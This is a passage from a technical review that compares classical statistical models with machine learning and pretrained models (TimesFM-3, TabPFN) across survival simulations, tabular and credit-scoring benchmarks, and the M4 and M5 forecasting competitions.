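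That second result is weaker evidence than it seems. Analysts have long had ways to let an effect in a Cox model change over time or follow a curve, but none of the studies that simulated such effects used them. Two of the ten studies also drew only one dataset per process, so they lost the main benefit of simulation, which is being able to repeat the comparison on many datasets.

Otieno, Häggström and Eriksson (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation study evaluating the predictive performance of Cox proportional hazards, and machine learning models*, simulated survival after a stroke from 17 variables, 1,000 times per setting, and compared the Cox model with a forest, boosted trees and a neural network. The tree methods predicted better when one variable had a strong squared effect that the Cox model left out, but the Cox model did well against all three once it included the squared term.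 The trees also had a modest edge when the researchers added hundreds of irrelevant variables to a sample of 500, though with 5,000 patients the Cox model was comparable.

Their check on the Swedish stroke registry fits the data-hunger findings. It used the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who died first. With all 70,289 patients, the four methods scored between 0.788 and 0.792. On a random 500, the Cox model scored 0.783, the best learned model 0.773 after tuning, and boosted trees 0.715. The uncertainty ranges at 500 patients overlap, so the order there is suggestive at most. The registry data also violated proportional hazards, according to a standard test, but the basic Cox model still performed about as well as the learned models.

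### A pretrained forecaster on nine known processes

Pretrained models are a different case because they need no large sample from the user. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) tested TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter network that Google released in August 2026. It forecasts a series from its past values.

They wrote nine processes:

| What the series does | Hand-specified method with the right form |
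|---|---|
| Wanders around 100, keeping 70% of its last deviation | ARIMA |
| The same, with shocks that linger for an extra step | ARIMA |
| Drifts upward in steps that resemble the previous step | ARIMA |
| Follows a yearly pattern that itself drifts | Seasonal ARIMA |
| Has a level, trend and yearly pattern that shift gradually | Exponential smoothing |
| Jumps once to a new level partway through its history | None |
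| Grows along an S-curve and levels off | None |
| Is zero in 70% of periods, with occasional demand | None |
| Wanders around 100, with calm and volatile spells | ARIMA, for the average |

ARIMA predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors, often after taking differences to remove a trend or seasonal pattern. Exponential smoothing keeps running estimates of the level, trend and season and adjusts them after each observation. Software chose the exact form of each. Ebrahim and El-Kotory also included Theta (smoothing plus a drift), the average of the ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta forecasts, and the seasonal naive rule. That rule repeats the value from one season earlier, or the last value if the series has no season.

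For each process they drew 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 points), 7,200 in all, and used every method to forecast the next 12 points. They fixed the processes, methods, measures and five expectations in a protocol before producing any forecast. This is a weak form of pre-registration, because by their own file timestamps they finished the protocol 22 minutes before the first forecast, and they did not deposit it with an outside registry. But they label everything they added later, including the worst-case comparison that their main result depends on.

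Their main measure was the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

MASE = (average size of the forecast errors) / (average size of y_t − y_{t−m} in the history)

Here y_t is the value at time t, and the lag m is 12 for the two seasonal processes and 1 for the others. When m is 12, the denominator is how far the series typically moved from the same month a year earlier. If sales typically differ from last year's by 10 units and the forecasts miss by 8, the MASE is 0.8. Dividing by the series' own movement lets researchers average over series with different units.

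For each of the 36 combinations of process and length, they divided each method's average MASE by that of the best method there.

| Method | Median ratio to the best | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the two-year seasonal series |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of three methods | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
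| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 was best in 16 combinations, and a hand-specified method was best in the other 20. In head-to-head tests against automatic ARIMA, TimesFM-3 won 11 and lost 9, and the rest were too close to call. Its advantage is that it was never far behind, which matters most to someone with thousands of mixed series and no time to examine each one. The other pretrained models, an earlier version of TimesFM and three competitors, lacked this advantage. Their worst ratios were between 2.18 and 3.06, about the same as ARIMA's or higher.

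Automatic ARIMA's error was 21 to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's when the data had a strong ARIMA-type seasonal pattern and covered at least four years. Adding the month of the year as an input made the network less accurate in seven of eight seasonal cases.

### Correct is not the same as estimable

In Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulations, automatic exponential smoothing did worst on the shortest series, even when the data came from a process that exponential smoothing describes exactly. With 24 monthly points from such a process, its MASE was 3.03, compared with 1.15 for TimesFM-3 and 1.14 for the seasonal naive rule. Ebrahim and El-Kotory had expected the hand-specified methods to win wherever their form was correct, and by the widest margin on the shortest series.

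Two years of data provided so little evidence of seasonality that the software never selected a seasonal model for these series, so it forecast December like any other month rather than overfitting a seasonal pattern. The naive rule did well because it has nothing to estimate. Its twelve-month season is set in advance, and each forecast repeats the value from the same month a year earlier.

Because the right formula was among the candidates, the approximation error was zero and the whole shortfall was estimation error. Part of that error comes from choosing the form and part from fitting its coefficients. To separate them, the researchers gave an ARIMA model the true form and let it estimate only the coefficients. This "oracle" beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 ARIMA cases, though in one of the 16 (the two-year seasonal series) most of the oracle's fits failed to converge. On the three non-seasonal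 ARIMA processes with 24 points, having to choose the form reduced automatic ARIMA's accuracy by 10 to 14%. An analyst who knows the form from the subject matter can therefore beat the pretrained model on a short series, but a program that has to find the form from the same few points often can't.

Theta estimates one fixed yearly pattern from the whole history, which is the wrong form for the drifting seasonal process. Its error there more than doubled as the history grew from 48 to 200 points, because the old years no longer resembled the new ones.

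The size of the worst-case gap depends partly on the forecasts used as the benchmark. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory reran the comparison with parameters drawn at random for every series, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to 1.56, while the lowest worst ratio among the hand-specified methods was 2.12. When they then made the hand-specified methods test for seasonality instead of giving them the period, these ratios became 1.55 and 1.58. The gap narrowed because the naive rule, which had been the best method on two-year series when it was given the period, became a weaker benchmark, not because ARIMA improved.

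### When forecasting zero wins

On the process with occasional demand, TimesFM-3's MASE was 22 to 27% lower than that of the best general-purpose hand-specified method, but a shop that ordered stock by the model's forecasts would constantly run out.

In this process a customer buys in 30% of periods and takes five units on average when they do, so mean demand is 1.5 units per period. Always forecasting 1.5 gives an average absolute error of about 2.1, while always forecasting zero gives 1.5, because zero is exactly right 70% of the time. Forecasting the median, which here is zero, gives the best expected score on any measure based on absolute errors. TimesFM-3's point forecast is its estimate of the median. A program that always forecast zero had the lowest MASE at every length.

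On squared error, which favours forecasts of the mean, the average of past demand beat TimesFM-3's standard forecast. Averaging TimesFM-3's full range of predicted outcomes made it as accurate as this simple average. Using past demand values as the list of possible outcomes also gave slightly better probability forecasts than TimesFM-3 did. Ebrahim and El-Kotory conclude that TimesFM-3 has no advantage here, but note that their simulated demand was independent from one period to the next, which is the case that most favours simple averages.

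### Longer horizons

When the forecasts were extended from 12 steps to 48, or four years of monthly data, TimesFM-3 still had a smaller worst-case error than automatic ARIMA through step 24. Over steps 25 to 48, ARIMA's was smaller, at 1.41 against 1.80 for TimesFM-3. These figures exclude the S-curve process, on which the pretrained models failed badly. After 200 points the series had levelled off near 200 and it stayed there, but all three pretrained models tested forecast a decline. TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last step, and its MASE was 8.37, against 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value. The researchers could not establish why the models forecast a decline, because nothing in the network's parameters explains its forecasts the way ARIMA's few coefficients do.

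### How far the simulated series resemble real ones

A simulation shows which method performs best on each process but not how often that process occurs in real data. The risks in van der Ploeg's patient data had little curvature, and a researcher who started with more strongly curved data might have ranked the methods differently.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory measured how closely their simulated series resembled 1,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, using four features such as the strength of the trend and of the seasonality. Only 48.5% of the real series had a simulated neighbour about as close as real series usually are to each other. Drawing the simulation parameters at random raised this to 75.8%. They then used the ten simulated series most similar to each real one to predict whether TimesFM-3 or ARIMA would forecast it better. The predictions had a correlation of only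 0.06 with the results and were no better than making the same guess for every series.

Google trained the network partly on artificial series, so its training data may have included processes similar to the simulated ones, though not these particular series. Its advantage over ARIMA was 4 to 6% larger on the three processes that no hand-specified method describes. Familiarity with similar processes would produce this pattern, but so would ARIMA's wrong form for these processes.

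The differences were smaller on real series. Over the official 18-month test period of the 1,000 M4 series, TimesFM-3 was level with the fifth- to seventh-ranked entries in the 2018 competition and behind the top four. It scored 0.862 against 0.891 for automatic ARIMA, on a scale where a simple seasonal baseline scores 1 and lower is better. Most of these series had more than 200 months of history. When the researchers cut each history to its last 24 months, TimesFM-3's lead over ARIMA in MASE widened from about 1% to 11%, as the simulations would suggest. With 48 months, the average of the three hand-specified methods was already level with TimesFM-3.

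The M4 series have been public for years, so the network may have trained on some of them. To avoid this problem, Ebrahim and El-Kotory forecast 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after the documented end of the network's training data. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540 against 0.607 for TimesFM-3, but the difference was not statistically significant and the medians were close (0.411 and 0.426). A few series account for much of the gap. For example, TimesFM-3 extrapolated the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates much further than they went.

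## Benchmarks on tabular data

A benchmark runs the same methods on many real tables, so unlike a simulation, it can measure how often each method wins on real data. Over the past twenty years, the leading methods on ordinary tables have changed from random forests and boosted trees to pretrained models. Their average lead over plain logistic regression has mostly been 0.02 to 0.08 in AUC.

### Hand's argument against complex methods

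In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), David Hand, a statistician known for his work on credit models, argued that complicated classifiers offered much less than published comparisons suggested. (A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who won't.) Hand thought that simple methods typically perform almost as well as sophisticated ones, and that uncertainties which ordinary tests ignore may be larger than the remaining difference. Lending has several such uncertainties. One is distribution shift, which Hand called population drift. Another is that a bank knows how the applicants it accepted repaid but not how the rejected ones would have, so its data are a biased sample of the people it has to judge. The definition of default, or the cost of a wrong decision, may also change after the bank has built its model.

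Drift alone doesn't favour simple methods, however. If a complex model has an AUC of 0.75, a simple one has 0.72, and both lose 0.04 when the population changes, the complex model is still ahead. Hand's argument holds only if the complex model loses more, perhaps because it relied on details of last year's applicants, or if performance varies so much from year to year that a lead of 0.03 means little.

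The journal printed several replies. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that researchers oversell new methods but denied that this rules out important progress. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, accepted that there had been substantial advances and questioned only their size in practical problems. One of Friedman's examples was a program that reads postal codes, and Hand allowed that the advantage there could be real because he imagined that postal codes look much the same from year to year. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, added evidence that extra complexity often brings diminishing returns, but also described a way to compare classifiers when error costs or class proportions are unknown. If one classifier wins under every plausible combination, its lead matters even when the actual combination is unknown. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected someone with Hand's experience to present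 more cases in which complex models had failed.

### The gap to logistic regression

Later benchmarks measured the gap on a larger scale. *Random forest versus logistic regression* (Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix, 2018) compared the two methods on 243 real datasets, using the forest's default settings and a design modelled on clinical trials. The forest was more accurate on about 69% of the datasets, and its mean AUC was 0.041 higher (confidence interval 0.031 to 0.053). *Don't dismiss logistic regression* reports a wider gap of 0.061 (0.87 for the forest, 0.81 for the regression) on 556 datasets from OpenML, a public repository.

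| Study | Tables | Learned method | Lead over logistic regression in mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couronné and colleagues | 243 | Random forest | 0.041 |
| *Don't dismiss logistic regression* | 556 | Random forest | 0.061 |
| The same, small tables only | 277 | Random forest | 0.077 |
| Baesens and colleagues | 14 (loans) | Random forest | 0.024 |
| The same | 14 (loans) | CatBoost | 0.035 |
| The same | 14 (loans) | TabPFN-3 | 0.050 |

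The third row is surprising because its tables have only 50 to 2,500 rows and 5 to 110 variables, and van der Ploeg's simulations suggest that forests lose most of their advantage on samples that small. The study used a "naive" regression without interaction terms, and it later examines how much of the gap those missing terms explain. The choice of tables may also matter. *Beyond IID* (2026), a more recent benchmark study by Lennart Purucker and colleagues, examined 1,128 public datasets and kept only 142. Most of the others were duplicates, did not represent a real application, or did not come from a prediction task. A large lead on unfiltered public tables may therefore be weak evidence of a similar lead at a bank or a factory, and the forest's lead on the loan data is the smallest in the table.

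Small differences between benchmarks can also come from unreported choices. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026), 127 graduate students each ran six older methods on three of 18 tables. With all the training data, boosting was best on half of the tables and random forests on a third, while linear models lagged on yes-or-no outcomes. The students followed one protocol and used the same random seed, yet their estimates of how fast a method's error falls with more data differed by about 14%. The protocol left some choices open, such as how to fill in missing values.

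### Why trees beat neural networks

For a long time, neural networks trained from scratch on a single table usually lost to tree-based models. Leo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux looked for the reason in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022). On medium-sized tables of around 10,000 rows, trees performed better even without counting the networks' longer training time. The researchers then altered the data to try to remove one suspected advantage of trees at a time, and checked whether the gap shrank.

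The researchers first smoothed the outcome in the training data so that it changed gradually between similar cases. The trees became clearly less accurate, while the networks' accuracy barely changed, so part of the trees' lead had come from fitting abrupt steps, such as a risk of default that jumps at the third late payment. Next, the researchers removed the least informative columns, which narrowed the gap, and added useless ones, which widened it. A tree can ignore a useless column by never splitting on it, but an ordinary network mixes all the columns in its first layer and has to learn to cancel the useless ones. Finally, the researchers replaced the columns with random weighted mixtures of all of them. The networks then beat the trees, because a tree splits on one column at a time and benefits when each column has its own meaning, like income or age.

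The survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) adds more practical reasons: trees handle categories such as occupation without a separate encoding step, and they tolerate noise and missing values better.

### How TabPFN predicts without fitting

TabPFN takes a different approach. It is a line of pretrained networks from the company Prior Labs, and PFN stands for "prior-data fitted network". Each network trains beforehand on millions of artificial tables, in a cycle that Baesens and colleagues describe:

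1. A program draws a random recipe for making a table. In recent versions the recipe is a structural causal model, a set of variables in which each one is computed from its causes plus some noise.
2. The program generates a table from the recipe, with input columns and an outcome column.
3. It hides the outcome in some of the rows.
4. The network takes the table as input and outputs probabilities for the hidden outcomes.
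5. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights so that the true outcomes become more probable.

After pretraining, the weights stay fixed. A lender's past loans and new applicants form another table with some outcomes missing, like the tables in step 4.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes what happens to such a table inside the network. One stage works down each column and encodes every value in relation to the others in that column. The next compresses each row into a fixed-length list of numbers. In the last, the network compares the past loans with one another and each applicant with the past loans. For outcomes that are categories, the prediction is then a weighted average of past outcomes:

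P(default) = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₙyₙ

Here y is 1 for a past loan that defaulted and 0 for one that did not. The weights a are positive and add up to 1. The network computes a list of numbers q for the applicant and a list kᵢ for each past loan i, and gives that loan a weight proportional to e^(q·kᵢ/√D), where D is the length of each list. Suppose four past loans have weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the second defaulted. The applicant's probability of default is then 0.3. The real model averages over several sets of weights and several altered copies of the table. TabPFN learns its similarity formula in pretraining, unlike a kernel method, and the resulting weights depend on the whole table.

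The advantage on short tables comes from a prior, an assumption about which relationships are likely before seeing the data. Its influence shrinks as the number of rows grows. Suppose a lender has made ten loans to beekeepers and none defaulted. The observed default rate is 0%, which is implausibly low as an estimate of the risk. If experience with other groups counts as five extra loans, one of which defaulted, the estimate becomes 1/15, or 6.7%. Once the lender has made 1,000 such loans with 50 defaults, the same prior moves the estimate only from 5.0% to 5.1%.

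TabPFN's prior covers whole relationships rather than one rate. In theory, its prediction approximates an average over all the recipes that could have produced the table, giving more weight to recipes that are common in pretraining and fit the rows well. Baesens and colleagues note that the prediction would equal this average only with unlimited artificial tables, a large enough network and successful training. The prior reduces estimation error because the network doesn't have to learn from 500 loans alone that, for example, most columns matter little.

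The prior can also be wrong. Real borrowers may behave unlike anything in the artificial tables, and the network would then favour relationships that don't fit them. Baesens and colleagues mention another explanation for the good results, which is that pretraining in effect tunes the model's settings across many tasks in advance. Their benchmark cannot separate the two explanations, because competing pretrained models differ in too many ways at once.

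### A near-tie, and whether anyone can predict the winner

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, collected 8,558 datasets from three public sources and kept 3,030, using a language model for the first round of sorting. They ran boosted trees, neural networks trained on each table, and version 2 of TabPFN, all with default settings, and included no linear baseline. Because that version of TabPFN handles at most about 10,000 rows and 500 columns, the three-way comparison covered 1,815 datasets. TabPFN performed best on 34.5% of them, the networks on 33.9% and the trees on 31.6%.

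The tie depends on comparing the best score within each family. TabPFN was the only model in its family, while the others had several models and so several chances at a good score. By average rank of the individual models, TabPFN came first and the trees second. On these data, TabPFN would therefore be the best choice for someone who needs a single untuned model for a small table.

The tables on which each family won differed on average:

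| Mean over the tables won | Boosted trees | Networks | TabPFN v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 6,144 | 8,260 | 2,773 |
| Share of categorical columns | 44% | 57% | 37% |
| Skewness of the columns | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

TabPFN's wins on short tables are what a learned prior would produce. Skewness measures how lopsided a column's values are, as incomes are when a few people earn very much. Jiang and colleagues attribute the trees' success on skewed columns to trees using only the order of the values. But they cut off extreme values and then applied a rank-based transformation to the numerical columns for every model, which doesn't fit well with this explanation.

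Differences between averages may also be of little use for a single table. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) computed hundreds of properties for each of the 51 hand-picked tables in TabArena, a continually updated benchmark with careful tuning. After correcting for the number of properties they tried, they found none that was reliably linked to whether networks or trees did better. They also held out one table at a time and used the properties to predict its winning family, but this did not do meaningfully better than always naming the family that won more often. They suggest that 51 tables may be too few to show a pattern, or that tables vary too much for such general properties to capture one. Trying several methods on one's own held-out data is still safer than choosing from a list of properties.

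### Random, later and unfamiliar cases

TabArena splits its tables at random into training and test rows, which suits only some uses. An investigator looking for fraud among old transactions can test on a random sample of them, but a bank that wants to block new fraud has to test on later transactions. A model meant for new hospitals should be tested on hospitals absent from its training data. Purucker and colleagues built BeyondArena to include all three kinds of test, which they call random, temporal and grouped splits. Its 142 datasets have from 100 to a million training rows. They compared 11 models: linear or logistic regression, five tree methods, two networks trained on each table, and three pretrained models. They tuned the conventional models and combined the tuned versions, but ran the pretrained ones without tuning.

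The pretrained models led on tables with up to 10,000 rows and on random splits. On half of all datasets they were significantly better than everything else, and on another 20% at least one of them matched the best conventional model. They clearly lost on 42 datasets, mostly large tables, tables with many columns or categories, and tables with temporal or grouped splits.

Many of those properties occur together. For example, 57% of the datasets with temporal splits had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. When the researchers analysed the properties jointly, only large size (more than 100,000 rows) and grouped splits, which test models on unfamiliar groups, still significantly worsened the rank of the best pretrained model. Testing on later data, which bears on Hand's point about drift, did not by itself detectably hurt the pretrained models relative to the others,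 though a modest effect could go undetected with 142 datasets.

How the data are split into training and test sets also affects which model looks best. Repeating the test with random splits on two grouped datasets produced a substantially different ranking and distorted the accuracy estimates.

In September 2026 Prior Labs released a successor, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports first place on both TabArena and BeyondArena. To address some of the weak points that BeyondArena had exposed, the developers shifted the artificial training tables towards grouped data, many columns and many categories. Tuned combinations of neural networks still lead on grouped, temporal and large tables, but by less than before. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional models on grouped and temporal data and leads elsewhere. A slower variant that does more computing for each prediction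 beat RealMLP, the strongest conventional model on BeyondArena, on 79% of the test splits. On TabArena it beat the best conventional model on 96% of the splits.

On some of the grouped tables, Prior Labs gave its models the column that identifies the group, although the standard BeyondArena procedure removes that column. The change has some justification, because Purucker and colleagues had found that their procedure put an earlier TabPFN at a disadvantage. However, Prior Labs made the change when testing its own product.

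Conflicts of interest are common in this literature. Purucker's team includes developers of TabPFN and of its pretrained rival TabICLv2, and one developer of RealMLP. Several members work with Prior Labs, and some also maintain TabArena. Their finding that pretrained models lose on large and grouped tables is more credible because it goes against the interests of most of them. Jiang and colleagues, from Huawei Cloud and Peking University, mostly ranked other people's models. Baesens and colleagues declare no competing interests, which makes their loan benchmark a useful outside check on TabPFN.

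### Credit scoring in detail

The 14 loan datasets in that benchmark range from 1,000 to 532,428 borrowers, with default rates from 6.7% to 40%. Baesens and colleagues tuned the conventional methods with 20 trials each and left the pretrained models untuned. The pretrained TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than logistic regression on all 14 datasets and than CatBoost on 13. Pretraining alone was not enough to beat logistic regression. The first TabPFN, designed for tables of up to 1,000 rows, had an average AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.715 for logistic regression.

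To test the effect of dataset size, the researchers sampled nine of the larger datasets at sizes from 100 loans upward. With 750 loans, the pretrained model TabPFN-3 scored 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. CatBoost's boosted trees thus barely improved on regression at this size, as the simulations would suggest. With 30,000 loans, TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost had shrunk from 0.023 to 0.009.

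The full datasets show the same tendency, with considerable scatter. TabPFN-3's AUC was 4.5% higher than CatBoost's on a dataset of 5,960 home-equity loans and only 0.2% higher on one of 80,000. The one dataset where CatBoost won had 307,511 borrowers. But the largest gain, 5.9%, was on a bank's private dataset of 100,000.

Rare defaults are a separate difficulty, since a bank may have many loans to large companies and hardly any defaults to learn from. The researchers imitated this by deleting defaulters from six datasets until very few were left:

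| Default rate | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25% | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

Baesens and colleagues emphasise that TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost grew from about 0.012 to 0.035. But its lead over logistic regression fell from 0.067 to 0.029, and logistic regression lost the least accuracy of the three. Logistic regression has few coefficients, so it needs few defaults to estimate them. The figures in the second row are also noisy. The smallest of the six datasets has 30,000 borrowers, and deleting defaulters until the default rate is 0.25% would leave only about 60, or 12 in each of the five test portions. Deleting defaulters at random also does not reproduce a portfolio in which default is rare because the borrowers are unusually safe.

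A linear model fell further behind in a second task, predicting what share of the money a lender loses when a borrower defaults. In many portfolios these losses cluster near zero and near the full amount, so a linear model fits them poorly. On seven datasets, linear regression explained 34% of the variation in losses, CatBoost 49% and TabPFN-3 54%.

The data preparation may have put the trees at a disadvantage. When a dataset had more than 99 usable columns, the researchers replaced them with at most 99 weighted mixtures of the originals. Grinsztajn and colleagues had found that mixing columns hurts trees in particular. This step could have affected up to three of the 14 default datasets, although one of the three is the dataset that CatBoost won.

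The benchmark is also limited by its five-fold cross-validation, which tests models on other loans from the same dataset rather than on loans from later years or other banks. Baesens and colleagues call for tests of both kinds. The benchmark therefore does little to test Hand's two main concerns about lending, which are drift and the missing outcomes of rejected applicants.

Banks still use logistic scorecards as their reference. Baesens and colleagues write that if any type of model can claim to be the industry standard, it is the linear one. Regulation is a large part of the reason. European data-protection and AI law and the international Basel rules on bank capital require lenders to show that their risk models are explainable and do not discriminate against disadvantaged groups. In a scorecard, the points show what each fact about an applicant contributed. With boosted trees, banks need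 a second method to divide each prediction among the variables. With a pretrained model, those explanations might also change whenever the bank supplies a different set of past loans.

Supervisors also expect a bank to validate its model and monitor it over time. With TabPFN, the bank has to check the supplier's network, its own choice of past loans and the two combined, and it may have to check again when the supplier releases new weights. A modest gain in AUC has to justify that work, as well as the work of correcting TabPFN-3's low default estimates if the bank uses them to decide how much capital to hold.

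## Forecasting competitions on sales, economic series and life outcomes

In an open competition, each team enters the method it knows best and has good reason to tune it well. A method is therefore less likely to lose because of poor tuning than in a benchmark where one group of researchers runs every method. The organisers score the entries against outcomes that no team has seen, which also makes data leakage much less likely.

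The M5 competition of 2020, in which teams forecast sales at Walmart, shows why hiding the outcomes matters. For about three months, teams could submit forecasts for one four-week period and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers then released the sales from those weeks and asked for forecasts of the next four without feedback, and only one set of forecasts per team counted. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) report in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that 415 of the 5,507 teams beat the best standard benchmark. If every team had picked its best submission, 672 would have beaten it. A researcher who tries many versions of a new method on the test data and publishes the best one makes the method look better in the same way.

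Competitions have their own biases. The winner among thousands of teams is probably lucky as well as good, so its margin somewhat overstates how well its method would do next time. Entrants also select themselves, and if few specialists in the older methods take part, the comparison relies on whatever baselines the organisers supply for those methods.

### M4: pure, combined and hybrid forecasts

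The M competitions grew out of a 1979 study by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and a colleague. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020), in *The M4 competition*, recall that statisticians did not welcome its main finding. Naive 2, a rule that repeats the last value after adjusting for the season, was 1.4% more accurate than ARIMA. The competitions of 1982 and 1993 gave similar results. In the third, in 2000, Theta was 2.46% more accurate than Naive 2.

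M4, in 2018, used 100,000 series, ranging from yearly to hourly. Of its 248 participants, 50 forecast all of them, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*. One of the main measures was the symmetric percentage error, or sMAPE:

sMAPE = average of 200 × |actual − forecast| / (|actual| + |forecast|)

*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) compared the entries with a benchmark that averaged several simple statistical forecasts. None of the six entries that relied on machine learning alone beat this benchmark, and only one of them beat Naive 2, which repeats the last observed value after adjusting for seasonality. Of the 17 most accurate entries, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical methods. The runner-up averaged seven statistical methods and one machine learning method, with weights set by a machine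 learning model. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. His sMAPE, which measures error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and actual values, was 9.4% lower than the benchmark's and 16.1% lower than Naive 2's. On this measure, a forecast of 110 when the actual value is 90 scores 20.

Six entries are too few to rule out pure machine learning. *Forecasting with sktime*, which re-ran parts of M4 with a new software package, reports that simple learned methods beat the statistical ones on the hourly series and came close to the M4 winner. The winners' lead over statistical methods was also smaller than it first appeared. Makridakis and colleagues note in their M5 report that the median of four statistical methods' forecasts was about as accurate as the two best M4 entries.

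Smyl's method is a good example of people and data sharing the work of choosing a formula. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, explains that the M4 series came without dates, so a network could not tell which month it was looking at, and that their seasonal patterns varied. He therefore used exponential smoothing to track a level *l* and a seasonal factor *s* for each series. For monthly data the updates are:

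- l_t = α · y_t / s_t + (1 − α) · l_{t−1}
- s_{t+12} = β · y_t / l_t + (1 − β) · s_t

Here y_t is the observed value, and α and β set how quickly the estimates change. The network's input is the recent values after division by the level and the season, and its output stands for the trend. The forecast h months ahead is

l_t · s_{t+h} · e^(network output for month h)

If the level is 200, the December factor is 1.3 and the network's output for December is 0.05, the forecast is 200 × 1.3 × e^0.05, or about 273. Each series has its own α, β and starting seasonal factors, but many series share the network's weights. Training adjusts all these parameters together to reduce forecast error. An ordinary exponential smoothing model is fitted only to the series it forecasts. Smyl calls training one model on many series "cross-learning" and considers it necessary for machine learning to succeed in forecasting.

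### M5: one model for thousands of products

The M4 series were mostly unrelated, which limited what a shared model could learn, but the M5 series were closely related. Walmart supplied about five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten stores, along with prices, holidays, other events, and the days when stores accepted federal food benefits. Teams forecast each product in each store, and the organisers added these up to get totals for departments, stores, states and the whole company, making 42,840 series in all.

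The accuracy measure squares each forecast error, scales it by the series' usual day-to-day movement, and gives more weight to products that bring in more money. The organisers rejected absolute errors because forecasts near zero would have scored well, as in the simulations of occasional demand.

The best of the 24 benchmarks, which fitted exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the forecasts, scored 0.671. The winner, YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea with little forecasting experience, scored 0.520, or 22.4% lower. Every team in the top 50 beat the benchmark by more than 14%. Most of the leading teams that described their methods used LightGBM, a program for gradient-boosted trees, although the third-place team averaged 43 neural networks.

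Im trained 220 LightGBM models. Each covered a whole store, a product category within a store, or a department within a store, and his forecast for a product was the average of the six models that covered it. The inputs included past sales, prices, promotions, events and the calendar. Training on many products together helps because a shop that has never discounted a particular cereal has no record of how a discount would affect its sales, but a model trained on the whole department can learn this from products that have been discounted. Together, Im's models could learn from up to 58 million daily sales figures, compared with fewer than 2,000 for a model of one product in one store.

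The gain was much larger for totals than for single products:

| What is forecast | Exponential smoothing | Im's boosted trees | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| One store | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| One department in one store | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
| One product, all stores | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% |
| One product in one store | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |

Much of the error in forecasting a single product's sales is chance, such as whether three customers or five want it on a Tuesday. No method can predict that, and it largely cancels when thousands of products are added together. Errors that products share, such as missing a holiday or a general rise in sales, don't cancel. The boosted trees apparently made fewer of these shared errors. That would help a company plan its staffing and warehouses, but a manager deciding how many jars to put on one shelf would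 gain only about 3% in accuracy.

The other benchmarks give some idea of where the advantage came from:

| Method | Series per model | Outside variables | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing of total sales | One | None | 0.720 |
| The same | One | Events, food-benefit days | 0.679 |
| ARIMA of total sales | One | None | 0.796 |
| The same | One | Events, food-benefit days | 0.691 |
| Random forest | One | None | 1.010 |
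| Random forest | Many | None | 1.065 |
| Neural network | One | None | 0.977 |
| Neural network | Many | None | 0.961 |
| Im's boosted trees | Many | Prices, promotions, events, calendar | 0.520 |

Neither learning a model's form from data nor pooling was enough on its own. The pooled forest and network did much worse than exponential smoothing, although these were crude models that used only the last 14 days and two summary figures for each product. Adding two outside variables cut the error of the statistical methods by 6% and 13%. No statistical benchmark used prices, so Im's 22.4% lead partly reflects better information. Makridakis and colleagues credit seasonality, outside variables, pooling and the trees' ability to fit nonlinear patterns, but the competition does not show how much each contributed to the winning entry.

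The ranking also depended on the scoring rule. When the organisers instead ranked the top 50 teams on each series separately and averaged the ranks, Im fell to 13th. The runner-up, Matthias Anderer, fell to 47th, below the exponential smoothing benchmark. His trees used only prices and the calendar, not past sales, and he scaled their forecasts to match a neural network's forecasts of the totals. This worked well for the high-revenue totals that dominated the official score but poorly for most individual products. M5 also tested only one retailer over one four-week period, although LightGBM had won earlier contests on grocery sales and restaurant visits.

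### Pretrained forecasters

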